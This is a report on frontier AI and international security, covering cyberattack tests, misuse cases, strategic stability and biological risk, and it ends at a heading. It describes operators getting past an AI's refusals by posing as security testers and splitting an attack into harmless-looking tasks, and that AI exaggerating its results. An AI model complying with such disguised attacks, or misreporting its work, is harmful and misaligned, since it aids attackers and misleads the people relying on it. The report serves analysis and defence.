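# International security risks from frontier AI: misuse, unpredictability and concentrated development

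## What frontier AI is and why it raises questions of international security

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. These systems write text and software, interpret images, answer scientific questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A small number of companies build them, mostly for civilian customers. Security analysts nonetheless treat them as an international security issue for three reasons. First, people can use the systems to carry out attacks. Second, developers cannot fully predict what a new system will be able to do or how it will behave. Third, so few companies and countries can build these systems that others may see a lead in AI as a sign that the leader will become more powerful than they are.

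Definitions of frontier AI differ. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines it as "highly capable foundation models" that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. (A foundation model is one that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks.) The definition says "could" because developers often learn what a model can do only after they have built it, and Anderljung and colleagues wanted rules that would apply before then. As a rough marker, they suggested a training run of about 10^26 arithmetic operations, perhaps more than any developer had used at the time. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), the work of a China-led group of companies and institutes, defines frontier AI by capability alone. It includes agents, robots and specialised models, whereas Anderljung and colleagues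 left out narrow systems such as those that search for toxic molecules. Inspectors can count operations fairly easily, but a threshold based on that count may miss a strong model trained with fewer operations. Applying a definition based on capability requires someone to test the models.

### How a frontier model is made

To build a frontier AI system, developers gather text, images and computer code from across the internet, clean and filter the collection, and run it through a neural network, a program made of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, recorded as a number called a weight. A language model's basic task in training is to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a passage. When the prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that the error would have been smaller. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. According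 to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

A frontier model's abilities emerge as training adjusts its weights, not from instructions written by programmers. The finished model is a very large file of numbers whose workings researchers still understand poorly. A new model can therefore surprise the people who made it.

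A second stage, post-training, turns the raw model into something useful. Developers show it worked examples, then reward it for outputs that people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, for answers that a computer confirms are correct. They also train it to refuse harmful requests. Much of the recent progress has come from this stage and from giving the model more computing time to work through intermediate steps before it answers.

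To deploy the model, a company then surrounds it with other software, such as a chat window, filters that block dangerous questions or answers, and connections to the web. The same model becomes an agent when the company gives it tools and a goal and lets it run in a loop, where it plans a step, takes it (for example, by running a program or filling in a form), reads the result and plans the next step.

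A model's weights matter most for security because anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them, and these open-weight models cannot be recalled. Users can remove the model's refusals and run it where nobody is watching. Leaks have the same effect. Anderljung and colleagues recount that Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its model LLaMa in February 2023, and that users had posted them on several websites within a week. Developers can also imitate a model without its weights through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some researchers have done this effectively with as few as 1,000 examples. A frontier model is therefore very expensive to make but cheap to copy or imitate, and much of the disagreement over how to govern the technology stems from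 this difference.

### Strategic stability, the security dilemma and the puzzle of war

Security scholars were working on the relevant ideas long before modern AI. States have no higher authority to protect them, so they arm themselves. This creates a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to be safer make others less safe, and they respond in kind, even if no state started with aggressive plans. Strategic stability is the condition in which no state sees an advantage in attacking first or escalating in a crisis. Between nuclear powers, it depends on second-strike forces, which are weapons that would survive an attack and could be used to retaliate.

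Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, describe how AI might disturb both. Better collection and analysis of data could let a state track missiles and submarines that were once safe from discovery. A rival that feared for its deterrent would then have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if its aims were defensive, and the fighting that followed need not involve AI. States already feel pressure to break into one another's networks in advance, and tools that favour the attacker would add to it. They presented the nuclear case as an illustration whose plausibility "remains to be seen". The argument does not strictly depend on the tracking working, however, because a government would have the same incentive to escalate if it only believed its submarines were exposed.

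Fear and rivalry alone do not explain why states fight. War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that can roughly foresee how it would end should do better by agreeing to something like that outcome without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) formalized this puzzle with a small model that later work still uses.

Two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, such as a stretch of territory. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability *p*, and the war costs each side *c*. The value of war is therefore:

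- for A: *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 − *c* = *p* − *c*
- for B: (1 − *p*) − *c*

A and B could instead divide the prize, with shares of *x* for A and 1 − *x* for B. A prefers the deal to war if *x* is more than *p* − *c*. B prefers it if 1 − *x* is more than 1 − *p* − *c*, or equivalently if *x* is less than *p* + *c*. Both therefore prefer a deal to war whenever *x* is between *p* − *c* and *p* + *c*. With *p* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.1, that means any share for A between 0.5 and 0.7. The range is 2*c* wide, so there is more room for a settlement when war would do more harm to both sides.

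The result needs only modest assumptions: the parties can divide the prize, neither enjoys gambling, and there is some true probability of victory, even if they do not know it. An explanation of war between rational states has to show why they fail to agree on a deal within the range both prefer to war. Fearon found two convincing reasons, one of which is private information. Suppose A puts its chance of victory at 0.8 while B puts A's chance at 0.5. A will accept no less than 0.7 and B will concede no more than 0.6, so no deal is acceptable to both. Neither can simply believe what the other says about its strength, because each can get a better deal by exaggerating.

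The other reason is that states cannot bind their future selves. Let A's chance be 0.6 today but 0.95 in a few years. A will then be able to insist on at least 0.85, which leaves B with 0.15 at most. By fighting now B can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. A would gladly promise to keep to a fair division later, but nothing would hold it to the promise once it was strong. This is the logic of preventive attack, and Fearon's point is that the broken promise does the damage, rather than the growth in power as such. (He allowed a third possibility, a prize that nobody can divide, but thought it rare; Powell (2006) argued that such cases are really commitment problems too.)

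Frontier AI could plausibly supply both reasons. Governments may disagree about what a rival's secret or barely tested system would do in a conflict, and a country that is behind may expect the gap to widen. But Fearon's rational account covers only disagreements that come from private information. If two governments have the same evidence about a hard-to-judge new system and still reach different conclusions, he would attribute that to the limits of human reasoning. This may well be the more common case with a technology that surprises its own makers, and more openness between rivals would do less to resolve such disagreements.

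### From malicious use to structure

Analysts identified the three features one at a time. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) examined misuse in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which drew on a workshop held in Oxford the year before. They sorted threats into digital, physical and political ones, and argued that AI would expand existing threats, introduce new ones and change the typical character of threats. Their standard example was spear phishing, in which a fraudulent message is written for a particular victim. It works better than mass mailing but takes skilled labour to research the target and write something believable. If AI automates both tasks, an attacker can send convincing, tailored messages in bulk, even in a language they don't speak. Brundage, Avin and colleagues also expected attacks to become harder to attribute, which matters for war because a state that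 cannot tell who attacked it may blame the wrong government.

Brundage and colleagues set aside dangers that arise between actors who mean no harm, such as a race in which competing groups neglect safety. They called these threats "real, important, and urgent" but left them to others.

Analysts had been dividing AI risk into misuse, where somebody uses a system to do harm, and accident, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories concentrate on the last link in a causal chain, and they added a third, structure. They illustrated it with the railways of 1914, where the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. On one well-known but disputed reading, interlocking timetables forced governments into rapid, all-or-nothing mobilisation and so helped to bring on the First World War.

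The conditions in which a technology is developed also shape it. When an Uber test car killed a person in 2018, it had detected the victim early enough to brake, investigators later found, although commentators had blamed its vision system. Engineers who felt pressure to impress a new chief executive had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive car would compare badly with competitors' vehicles. Zwetsloot and Dafoe noted that such pressures are harder to relieve between states, because no regulator stands above them.

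Anderljung and colleagues identified three problems for regulators. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and go undetected, it is difficult to stop people from misusing a model once it is in service, and capabilities spread quickly through publication, imitation or theft. Each problem makes the others worse. A developer cannot guard against a capability it does not know about, and by the time anyone discovers it, criminals or hostile governments may already have the model.

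*Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), is the fullest application of the scheme of misuse, accidental and structural risk to war and peace. It classes the harm a technology does when it works well as accidental, such as the combustion engine's damage to the climate. Its structural risks are shifts of power within and between states, people's growing dependence on AI, the strains of a supply chain that depends on minerals, energy and cheap labour, and a dilemma over openness. Publishing the best models benefits armies and criminals, but withholding them may lead the countries left out to resort to other, disruptive ways of keeping up.

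These schemes overlap with misuse, unpredictability and concentration without matching them exactly.

| Source | Misuse | Unpredictability | Concentration | What does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | Digital, physical and political attacks | Flaws in AI systems that attackers exploit | Outside their scope | Rapid spread of AI methods |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse | Accident | Part of structure | Exposed nuclear forces; pressure to cut corners |
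| Anderljung and colleagues | Deployment safety | Unexpected capabilities | No counterpart | Proliferation |
| Boulanin and colleagues | Misuse risk | Accidental risk | Shifts of power, part of structural risk | Dependence on AI; strains of the supply chain |

The terms in the concentration column match least well. Structural risk is a much broader idea than concentration, since a sensor network that exposes submarines would threaten stability even if fifty countries could build one. Proliferation and concentration seem like opposites, but they coexist because developing a model costs far more than copying one. A few firms hold the newest systems while the previous year's capabilities spread widely, so a government may have to worry about a rival's lead and about criminals with older models at the same time. Reducing one risk can then increase the other, since publishing a model's weights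 weakens the leading firms' control but also makes the model available to people who would misuse it.

The other boundaries are also unclear. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats structural risk as overlapping with misuse and accident rather than separate from them. Negligence is also hard to classify. Uber's engineers intended no harm, but what happened was not much of a surprise, and in the LessWrong discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one reader put such cases between accident and misuse. The three features are best treated as places to look for causes, and a single crisis could easily have causes in all three.

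### How experts rank the risks

Boulanin and colleagues asked a small group of specialists from government, universities, civil society and industry to rate how much the misuse of AI worried them, on a scale from 0 to 5. Fourteen of 15 gave political misuse (surveillance, deception, persuasion) a 5, and 9 of 15 gave cyberattacks the same score. Only 1 of 14 gave physical attacks a 5, though another 9 gave them a 4. The researchers also asked whether generative AI had created new threats or mainly enlarged old ones. Nine of 14 specialists saw new threats in the digital domain, 8 of 15 in the political domain and 3 of 11 in the physical domain.

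The scores come from fifteen invited people rather than a survey of the profession, and the questions covered only misuse, so the scores cannot show whether the group feared misuse more than accidents or arms races. The wider conversations that Boulanin and colleagues held with more than 200 experts between 2022 and 2025 are more informative on that point. Hardly any of the experts doubted that people would misuse AI, but they disagreed about how severe the damage would be. For accidental and structural risks, they disagreed about both likelihood and severity. Boulanin and colleagues also noticed that experts were biased towards what they knew best. AI researchers stressed what was new in a system, while specialists in fields such as biological weapons pointed to all the other things an attacker would need.

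Part of that dispute was about whether AI would keep improving quickly. Several experts whom Boulanin and colleagues cite expected progress to slow for lack of data, computing power or better algorithms. In November 2026, however, the World Internet Conference group reported another year of steady gains, with agents completing increasingly long tasks. How fast those gains will change economies and armies remains an open question.

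A much larger exercise puts the different kinds of risk on one scale. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for a Delphi study, a method in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. For each of 24 risks that fell within their own expertise, participants spread 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did so once on the assumption that governments and companies carry on as they are, and again on the assumption that these take practical, affordable precautions. These five risks came out as the most severe:

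| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5 to 10% |

The list covers misuse, unpredictability and concentrated development. Weapons and cyberattacks are forms of misuse. Competitive dynamics (the pressure to release unsafe systems in a race) and power centralisation both fall under concentrated development. Dangerous capabilities falls under both misuse and unpredictability, because it covers harm by malicious people, by systems that pursue the wrong aims and by systems that fail. False information means errors that systems spread inadvertently; deliberate disinformation was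 a separate item. The order of the five means little, since the scores are nearly identical and the margins of error overlap. The more informative result is that experts rated races and concentrated power about as highly as weapons, a comparison the SIPRI panel had no chance to make.

The percentages are a better guide to how experts rank the risks than to how probable any of them is. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, a loss of more than 100 billion dollars or the collapse of democratic norms, and Saeri and colleagues concede that these thresholds may not be equivalent. A 21 per cent chance of catastrophe is therefore not a 21 per cent chance of a million deaths. The participants were specialists in AI risk with no proven record in forecasting, and earlier research found that such specialists often rate extreme outcomes as far more likely than skilled forecasters do. They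 also scored only their own fields, where the bias that Boulanin and colleagues describe would be strongest. About 79 per cent of them came from Europe or North America.

Even the ranking of risks depends on the question asked. When Saeri and colleagues had all participants choose their three greatest concerns from the whole list, weapons and cyberattacks came first, with only 26.8 per cent of participants naming them, and power centralisation came second, with only 23.5 per cent. Competitive dynamics, which had matched the leading risks on severity, dropped out of the top five.

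## Misuse for cyberattacks and influence operations

Cyberattacks are the form of misuse with the most direct evidence. Governments have measured how well frontier models break into test networks, and AI companies have caught spies and criminals using their products. There are also many known cases of influence operations, in which a government secretly tries to sway opinion abroad, but the evidence that they have any effect is much weaker.

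### What AI changes at each stage of an attack

An attack on a company or a ministry usually begins with a search for a flaw in its software. All large programs contain mistakes, some of which let an outsider make the program do things its owner never intended. Specialists could spend weeks reading code to find one. A model reads faster, and an attacker can run many copies of it on many programs at once. The clearest sign of this change is the rate at which developers are fixing flaws. In November 2026 Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that the project maintaining the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. Horne credited AI with speeding up both discovery and repair, as Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber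 chief* (2026).

To break in, the attacker then has to write an exploit, a piece of code that uses the flaw reliably. Few people can do this for well-defended software, but AI lowers the skill required. AI also gives defenders less time to act once a fix is published, because the fix shows a careful reader where the flaw was, and anyone who has not installed it is still exposed. Many intruders never need an exploit. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, and that most of them got in by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

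An intruder who breaks into a network typically controls one unimportant machine at first, and has to map the network and gain further access to reach the machines that matter. Much of this work is slow and routine, so an AI agent probably saves more labour here than at any other stage of an attack. The agent can try again after each failure, and its operator can run the same attack on many networks at once.

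The last stage depends on what the attacker wants. Spies copy documents, criminals lock or steal files and demand a ransom, and a military unit may want to disable equipment. Sorting stolen material used to require analysts who knew the language and the subject, but a model can now do much of it in minutes. Destroying physical equipment such as a turbine also requires knowing how that particular plant works, and there is less evidence that AI helps with this.

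Lower costs make more targets worth attacking. An attacker who succeeds with probability *p* and gains *v* can expect to profit if *p* × *v* is more than the cost of the attack. If *p* is 10 per cent and an attack takes $20,000 of expert time, the target must be worth more than $200,000. If the attack takes $200 of computing instead, the threshold falls to $2,000, which would bring in small hospitals, town councils and minor suppliers to defence firms. These figures are illustrative, but the NCSC expects a change of this kind. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), it predicts that AI will let hostile actors work faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale, without changing their goals much.

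### The AI Security Institute's network tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, builds simulated company networks and has models attack them. One network, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, as The Decoder reported in *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. This version also completed the attack on a second AISI network, which simulates industrial equipment. The earlier version had not got past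 that network's ordinary office systems.

Results on such tests can jump suddenly, because a long attack fails if any one step fails. A model with a 90 per cent chance of passing each of 32 steps, without retries, would complete the attack about 3 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it would do so 72 per cent of the time. Real models can retry, so this is only a rough guide, but it helps to explain how a model can fail on every attempt and its successor succeed on all of them.

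Something similar happened on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network. AISI built it over five months with the security firm SpecterOps, giving it stronger defences and leaving out the weak route it had planted in earlier networks for the models to find. AISI reported the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The times and costs below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

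| OpenAI model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours, the figure in the headline, and cost about $50. AISI was more struck by how the models got in. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its networks before.

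The conditions were easier than those of a real attack, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) details. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The network had automated defences, but no security staff watched it or responded. The models had no login details, but a setup error gave them more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so they started much like an intruder who already had a foothold. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether a model could break in from outside or avoid detection by security staff. Other conditions, such as the lack of internet access and of real users to trick, made the task harder or had mixed effects. AISI describes the results as a lower bound.

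The public versions do have safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests of attempts to bypass its limits on hacking, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A patient attacker can still keep trying until a request succeeds, unless OpenAI's monitoring catches the account first.

Tests by the security company Irregular suggest a steadier rise in ability than Zero Energy does. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes a set of tasks on real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 per cent for GPT-6 Astra on the easy tasks, and from 17 to 39 per cent on the hard ones. Neither model solved any task in the top category, "Elite". An attacker using Astra would therefore still fail against many individual targets, but at these prices could afford to move on to others.

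### Documented use by spies and criminals

The best-known case of state-linked use dates from September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology firms, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The operators got round Claude's refusals by pretending to work for a security firm that was testing its clients' defences, and by splitting the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, from exploring the networks to sorting the stolen data. The operators made a handful of decisions, such as whether to move from exploring a network to attacking it.

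Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude also exaggerated its results and sometimes reported passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its output. The group mostly used hacking tools that anyone can download, so the new element was the labour that Claude saved. Outsiders have not been able to verify much of this account. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont, among others, criticised Anthropic for publishing none of the technical traces that other defenders would need to look for the same group.

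Criminals had used AI to reduce their labour in a similar way a little earlier. In an August 2025 threat report, Anthropic described an extortionist who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, a scale that would previously have suggested a team. The extortionist demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000.

By late 2026 attackers no longer needed an account with a leading AI company. The NCSC said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). It blamed freely available attack software, built for security testing, which people combine with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. One such package, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission. The NCSC added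 that attackers were exploiting only familiar weaknesses and that their software gave the typical attacker no new capability. On this evidence, AI has so far made ordinary attacks cheaper and more frequent, and no publicly documented attack by spies or criminals has yet involved the kind of original research that AISI saw in its tests.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography keeps messages secret and proves who sent them by relying on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Most of the flaws AI finds for attackers are mistakes in particular programs, which their makers can correct. A weakness in the mathematics, however, affects every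 product that uses the method, no matter how carefully its makers wrote the code.

Anthropic and OpenAI have not named the affected encryption methods and are keeping their own techniques secret, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the weaknesses are. The companies say that there is no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses do not affect the newer US "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics and which the government adopted to defend against future quantum computers. By their account the weaknesses have always existed, so someone else could already have found them. The official reaction suggests that the weaknesses are serious. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had told the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to the new standards, and *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026)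 links that warning to the companies' findings. Both companies had planned to take several years to move their own systems, but will now do so by mid-2027.

Who learned of the weaknesses first may matter as much to relations between states as how severe the weaknesses are. The companies told the US government before the public, and consulted it on what to disclose and when. Other governments have to consider that American intelligence may be able to read messages they thought secure, including old ones, since agencies can store encrypted traffic for years, hoping to break it later. These governments also now know there are weaknesses to find, and the statement points out that "American labs are not the only research labs". *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that the companies are restricting access to cryptographic research, which may slow others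 down but will not stop a capable state from searching with its own models.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

All of these abilities are useful to defenders too. A model that can find flaws for an attacker can also find them for the software's maker, who can look before the product goes on sale and repair each flaw for every customer at once. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues more generally that better tools for finding flaws may help attackers at first but favour defenders once the tools are good enough, because defenders will then have missed few flaws.

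In a simplified model, a program has 100 flaws. Attackers find each one with probability *a*, defenders find it first with probability *d*, and a given target has installed the fix with probability *r*. If the two searches are independent, attackers can use an average of 100 × *a* × (1 − *r* × *d*) flaws against that target.

| Situation | *a* | *d* | *r* | Usable flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides have weak tools | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 9 |
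| Both have moderate tools | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 25 |
| Both have strong tools | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 9 |
| Both have strong tools, but half of fixes go uninstalled | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | about 50 |
| Attackers get strong tools first | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 81 |

Garfinkel and Dafoe argued that the danger rises and then falls as the tools improve, which is what happens when everyone installs the fixes. If targets install only half of them, each improvement in the tools increases the danger. An attacker may need only one usable flaw, so a fall from 25 flaws to 9 could matter less than it seems. However, a well-designed network has several layers of defence, and an intruder has to get through more than one.

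Defenders got access to some of the strongest tools first. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview and launched an initiative, worth more than $100 million, to secure critical software before similar models spread. Some sceptics thought this exaggerated the threat. As Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts, they pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks and that no disaster had followed its release. Evidence from the autumn partly supports them. Software makers issued fixes at record rates, but by early November experts had not seen a matching rise in the exploitation of flaws. The NCSC's report of more AI-assisted attacks came three weeks later. Both may be true, since attackers can use AI for more of their work without the total number of attacks rising as quickly.

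Installing fixes is the weaker part of the defence. Hospitals and factories run old equipment that they cannot easily switch off, and some of its makers no longer exist. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that AI favours attackers for a related reason. He starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical, while defenders' problems are political. Attackers lose little if their AI agent breaks something, but a company that lets an agent reconfigure its payment system overnight may do itself more harm than a thief would. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised organisations to connect less equipment to the internet and to install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Few organisations work that fast. Until more do, faster discovery of vulnerabilities will probably help attackers more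 than the theory of an eventual defensive advantage implies.

### How an intrusion becomes a dispute between states

Governments decide how to respond to an attack partly based on who carried it out. To identify attackers, investigators look for clues such as custom tools, working hours and language mistakes. When many groups use the same attack software with the same open-weight model, these clues become less useful and one state can more easily imitate another. Anthropic could study the 2025 espionage campaign in detail because the attackers used its service and left a record there. A group that runs a model on its own machines leaves no such record with a provider.

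Criminals can also cause disputes between governments without meaning to. In May 2021 the ransomware group DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, and the company shut down the main fuel pipeline to the US East Coast for several days. President Biden said there was no evidence of Russian government involvement, but that Russia had some responsibility to deal with criminals on its territory. If small groups gain abilities that only intelligence services used to have, such incidents could become more frequent and more damaging, and governments will find it harder to convince others that they were not involved. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC warned that it expects AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years.

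Intrusions into military networks can also cause unintended escalation. Ben Buchanan explained in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2016) that states break into one another's systems for defensive reasons, to learn what a rival is planning, but the victim sees much the same thing it would see before an attack. An intruder who can read a command network can often disable it too. If the network also carries warnings of nuclear attack, its owner may fear losing those warnings in a crisis and act early. Cheap AI agents would let states enter many more networks, creating more occasions for this kind of misreading.

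Faster repair of software flaws is good for security in general, but it could add to the pressure to strike. States keep some flaws secret so that they can use them in a war. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 such flaws for *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017). The flaws remained usable for almost seven years on average, and outsiders discovered only about 6 per cent of them in a given year. If every software maker now searches its own code with a strong model, a way into an enemy's air defences might last only weeks. A government that expects both war and the loss of that access then has a reason to act while it can. This resembles the incentive for preventive attack, except that the advantage decays much faster.

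The pressure would be weaker if attackers could find new flaws as quickly as defenders repair old ones, since no single flaw would then be worth rushing to use. There are also older reasons to doubt that cyberattacks are a good way to start a war. Lennart Maschmeyer argued in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that improving an operation's speed, power or control usually reduces the other two. AI clearly helps with speed, but it is much less certain that a commander could trust an AI agent to cause exactly the intended damage, and that uncertainty may hold some governments back.

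### Influence operations

AI makes fake recordings, documents and commentators cheap to produce, but people may not believe them. The most cited case is a recording that spread online in Slovakia two days before the parliamentary election of September 2023. In it, Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with a journalist. Both called it a fake, and fact-checkers found signs of AI manipulation. Slovak law restricts campaigning in the last two days before an election, which made the recording harder to rebut. Robert Fico's party Smer, which opposed military aid to Ukraine, won by about five percentage points, and some commentators called it the first election that a deepfake had swung.

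Nobody has shown that the recording changed the election result. Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik wrote in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* in 2024 that many Slovaks had been receptive to pro-Russian disinformation long before the recording appeared, partly because trust in institutions was low and politicians themselves spread such claims. Separating the recording's effect from these conditions would require evidence about individual voters that does not exist.

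Many fakes may never reach many people. OpenAI reported in October 2026 on Russian and Iranian campaigns that had used ChatGPT, and some of their output had drawn little attention. AI makes the material easy to produce, but operators still have to find an audience that trusts the source.

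## Misuse for biological and chemical weapons

Evidence about biological and chemical weapons is harder to gather than evidence about hacking. AISI can let a model attack a simulated company network, but nobody can test a model by having volunteers build and release a weapon. Researchers instead test parts of the work, on paper or with harmless materials, and debate what the results imply for a whole attack. They are trying to measure uplift, which is how much a model increases a person's ability to do harm compared with the tools that person would otherwise use, usually a search engine.

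### The steps of an attack

Few groups want to kill large numbers of people with disease. Those that do need to know which organism or toxin would serve their purpose and how to work with it. They also need materials and equipment, manual laboratory skill, a way to produce enough of the agent, and a way to release it so that it reaches people, and they have to avoid arrest throughout. A chemical attack has much the same requirements, but chemicals do not multiply or spread from person to person, so the attacker has to make or steal the full amount used.

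The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and several years to work, but its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s caused no known illnesses. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people, far fewer than a well-made weapon could have killed.

A chatbot helps most obviously with knowledge. It can explain a scientific paper to a beginner. It can also look at a photograph of a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong, which may make up for some lack of laboratory skill. It cannot supply materials, and some DNA suppliers screen their orders. There is little public evidence about whether AI helps with large-scale production or release.

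Biological design tools are AI models trained on protein or genetic sequences instead of ordinary text. Scientists use them to propose new sequences with chosen properties. Jonas Sandbrink argued in 2023 that chatbots could enable more people to attempt an attack, while design tools could increase the damage that skilled people could do. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used such a tool to design viruses that infect only bacteria. Of about 300 designs, 16 worked, so even an expert team with a strong tool had to make and test many designs that failed.

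The distinction between chatbots and specialised software is becoming less sharp, because a chatbot that works as an agent can run such software itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a general-purpose model, reports leading results on most of the company's life-science tests, including protein design. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also points to automated laboratories, and to experts in neighbouring fields who could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. These experts already have laboratory skills, so they may gain more than a beginner would.

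Boulanin and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed a drug-discovery model to favor toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within six hours, it had proposed 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic. The researchers made none of them, and any of them might prove harmless, unstable or impossible to produce. Anyone using one as a weapon would still have to obtain the ingredients, some of which governments control, and make and deliver the chemical without being poisoned.

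### Why AI researchers and biosecurity specialists disagree

Suppose that a group has decided to attack and has a 50 per cent chance of completing each of the five tasks. If the tasks are independent, its chance of completing all of them is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 3 per cent. AI could improve those odds in different ways. These figures are illustrative and do not estimate the real danger:

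| Situation | Chance that one group succeeds | Chance that at least one of ten groups succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| All five steps at 50% | 3.1% | 27% |
| One step rises to 90% | 5.6% | 44% |
| All five steps rise to 70% | 16.8% | 84% |

AI researchers mostly test what models know, so they see that one step has become much easier and the group's overall chance of success has almost doubled. A biosecurity specialist may focus on the fact that the group still fails 94 times in 100, because the other four steps are as hard as before. This helps explain the split that Boulanin and colleagues noticed among their experts and in the literature, where biosecurity specialists point out that biological weapons were neither easy nor cheap for past state programmes to produce.

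Experts who disagree about how much AI helps an attacker can each be right about the step they know best. The overall risk depends on how many steps AI makes easier, because modest help with every step can do far more for an attacker than excellent help with one. It also depends on whether AI helps with the step that was holding attackers back. Making a step certain to succeed doubles the attacker's overall chance of success if that step already had a 50 per cent chance, but multiplies it by 20 if the step had a 5 per cent chance.

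In a real attack, a group can repeat a step that fails, and a group that is good at one step is probably good at others. The risk also depends on how many groups try. A chatbot may do little to make people want to kill, but if it makes an attack look easier, more of those who already want to may try.

### What experiments with people have found

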